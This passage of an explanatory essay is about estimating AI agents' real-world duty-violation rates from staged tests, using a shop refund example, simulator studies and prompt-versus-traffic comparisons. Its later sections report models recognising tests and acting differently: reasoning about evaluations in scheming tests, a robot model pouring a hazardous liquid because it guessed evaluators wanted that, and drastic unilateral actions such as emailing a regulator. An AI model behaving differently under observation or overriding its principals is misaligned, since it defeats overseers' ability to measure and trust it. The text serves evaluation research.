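Suppose half of the shop's 400 staged customers make obvious requests, such as "refund my $700 order". The other half are ambiguous, perhaps asking for several small refunds that add up to more than $500. The agent breaks the duty in 5% of the obvious cases and 40% of the ambiguous ones, so the suite reports 22.5%. If 90% of real large requests are obvious, the estimate is:

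(90% × 5%) + (10% × 40%) = 8.5%

Multiplying by the trigger rate of 1.2% gives about 0.1% of all runs. Other mixes would give quite different answers:

| Obvious requests among real triggers | Violations per real trigger | Violations over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 0.27% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 5.4% | 0.06% |

Staged tests can't show what share of real large requests are obvious. If 11 of the 12 large requests in the shop's ordinary runs were obvious, the Wilson interval for that share would be 65% to 99%. The estimated violation rate would fall from 17% to about 5% as the share rose across that interval. The shop could narrow the range of estimates by classifying old requests that human staff handled, provided customers ask an AI agent for refunds in much the same way. If 90 of 100 such requests were obvious, the estimated violation rate would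 be between 7% and 11%, before allowing for uncertainty in the staged rates.

The violation rate across all runs also depends on how often the trigger occurs in real use. Twelve large requests in 1,000 conversations are compatible with a trigger rate from 0.7% to 2.1%. Even if the 8.5% violation rate among triggered runs is exactly right, violations could occur in 0.06% to 0.18% of all runs.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in staged and real cases of each kind. An error about the common kind, obvious requests, changes the overall rate most. If the agent mishandled 10% of real obvious requests instead of 5%, the overall rate would rise from 8.5% to 13%. If it mishandled 60% of real ambiguous requests instead of 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 10.5%.

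Reweighting can't correct for kinds of situation the tests never sampled. If a tenth of real requests were of a kind the shop hadn't staged, and the rest had a violation rate of 8.5%, the overall rate could be from about 8% to 18%.

Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for very rare failures. An evaluator would sample more of the real conversations in which failures are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. The evaluator chooses how heavily to sample each group of conversations and so knows the weights needed for the correction, whereas invented scenarios have no such weights. But old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a new tool, so evaluators would still have to stage scenarios to test for those.

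### Simulated customers and real people

Two studies of the customer-service benchmark tau-bench tested whether a language model is a good substitute for a human customer. Both measured task success instead of violations of particular duties, and the human participants played assigned roles, so neither study's results can be used directly to correct a violation rate.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.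 A shop that tests its approval rule only on patient customers might miss violations that occur when an angry customer keeps insisting.

A simulator can make an agent look worse or better than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer. With human participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each task's simulated rate came from five runs and each difficulty level contained only three tasks.

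Replacing one simulator with another also raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real customers, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The evaluator should report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For a rare duty, the smaller set would have to include cases that trigger it.

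### Selected prompts, replays and real traffic

The failure-prone "Challenging Prompts" from OpenAI's study allow further comparisons with real use. The results for GPT-5.4 include:

| Misbehaviour | Failure rate on selected prompts | Incidents per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
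| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed about three times as often on violence prompts as on hate prompts, but in real replies violent content was about a third as common as hateful content. Differences in how often users raise each subject may explain part of this mismatch. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any extremism prompt, yet the rate of extremist content in real replies rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

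Williams and colleagues also used results from earlier models to convert the prompt scores into forecasts of real rates. Replaying ordinary conversations gave better forecasts in six of nine categories.

Replays are harder to make realistic when they include simulated tools, as in OpenAI's Codex trial. OpenAI showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of a run and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the tool simulator the original run, the project's code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This realism is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that an agent will keep its duties equally often in simulated and real runs.

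### Whether agents recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, the model seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much more like real ones, and all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations.

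A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about tests while it works. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

Souly and colleagues separate two reasons a model might suspect a test, an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. They re-created everyday coding tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The most accurate model could tell these re-creations from the real runs only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models found the staged sabotage tasks easier to recognise as staged. A staged result may still carry over if the real task would look just as suspicious. A $700 refund is ordinary enough that the shop can probably stage it convincingly.

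There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of other hazardous runs. That difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, since some scenarios may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. In one run, the model suspected a test, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard.

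A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may take more harmful actions if it thinks the services it is using are simulated, in which case the test results would overstate the risk in real use.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make staged tests harder to recognise. The tested model criticised each simulated message or tool response, and a second model rewrote it to look more like real use. Across up to 149 scenarios, concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

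This result doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the rewriting also changed the situations. Blunt harmful requests became subtler, and the model more often had a person to consult. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and had nobody to consult. An evaluator therefore can't assume that more realism will always raise or always lower violation rates.

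Developers can compare how often a model says it is being tested, both in staged cases and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in real traffic and in its safety evaluations, except those in which users tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Similar rates are reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Keeping staged and natural cases apart

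A report should put staged and natural cases in separate rows if readers will use it to estimate harm in real use or to compare agents tested on different suites. The same applies if the results will feed into a pooled or equal-weight average. For the shop's refund duty, the rows would be:

| Source of cases | Triggering cases | Violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 12 | 3 | 8.9% to 53.2% |
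| Staged, obvious | 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Staged, ambiguous | 200 | 80 | 33.5% to 46.9% |

The intervals assume independent cases, so they would need to be wider if the 400 staged cases were small variations on a few scripts. Merging the rows would give 93 violations in 412 cases, or 22.6%, which is not the violation rate for real customers or for either kind of staged customer.

Separate rows also let the shop check its reweighted estimate. If the true rate per real trigger were 8.5%, the agent would break the duty at least three times in 12 cases only about 8% of the time. So the ordinary conversations give some reason to suspect the estimate is too low, but 12 cases are too few to be sure.

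A developer who only wants to compare two versions of an agent on the same staged cases can use a single row, as long as they label the cases as staged. Different test formats may still need separate rows. Microsoft, for example, reports results for single prompts and longer conversations separately.

After release, the shop can add real cases to the table, sorted by kind. If the agent mishandled 8 of the first 50 obvious requests, the staged rate of 5% would look much too low, because an agent with that rate would mishandle 8 or more of 50 less than 1% of the time. The shop should then investigate how its real customers differ from the staged ones before using the reweighted estimate again.
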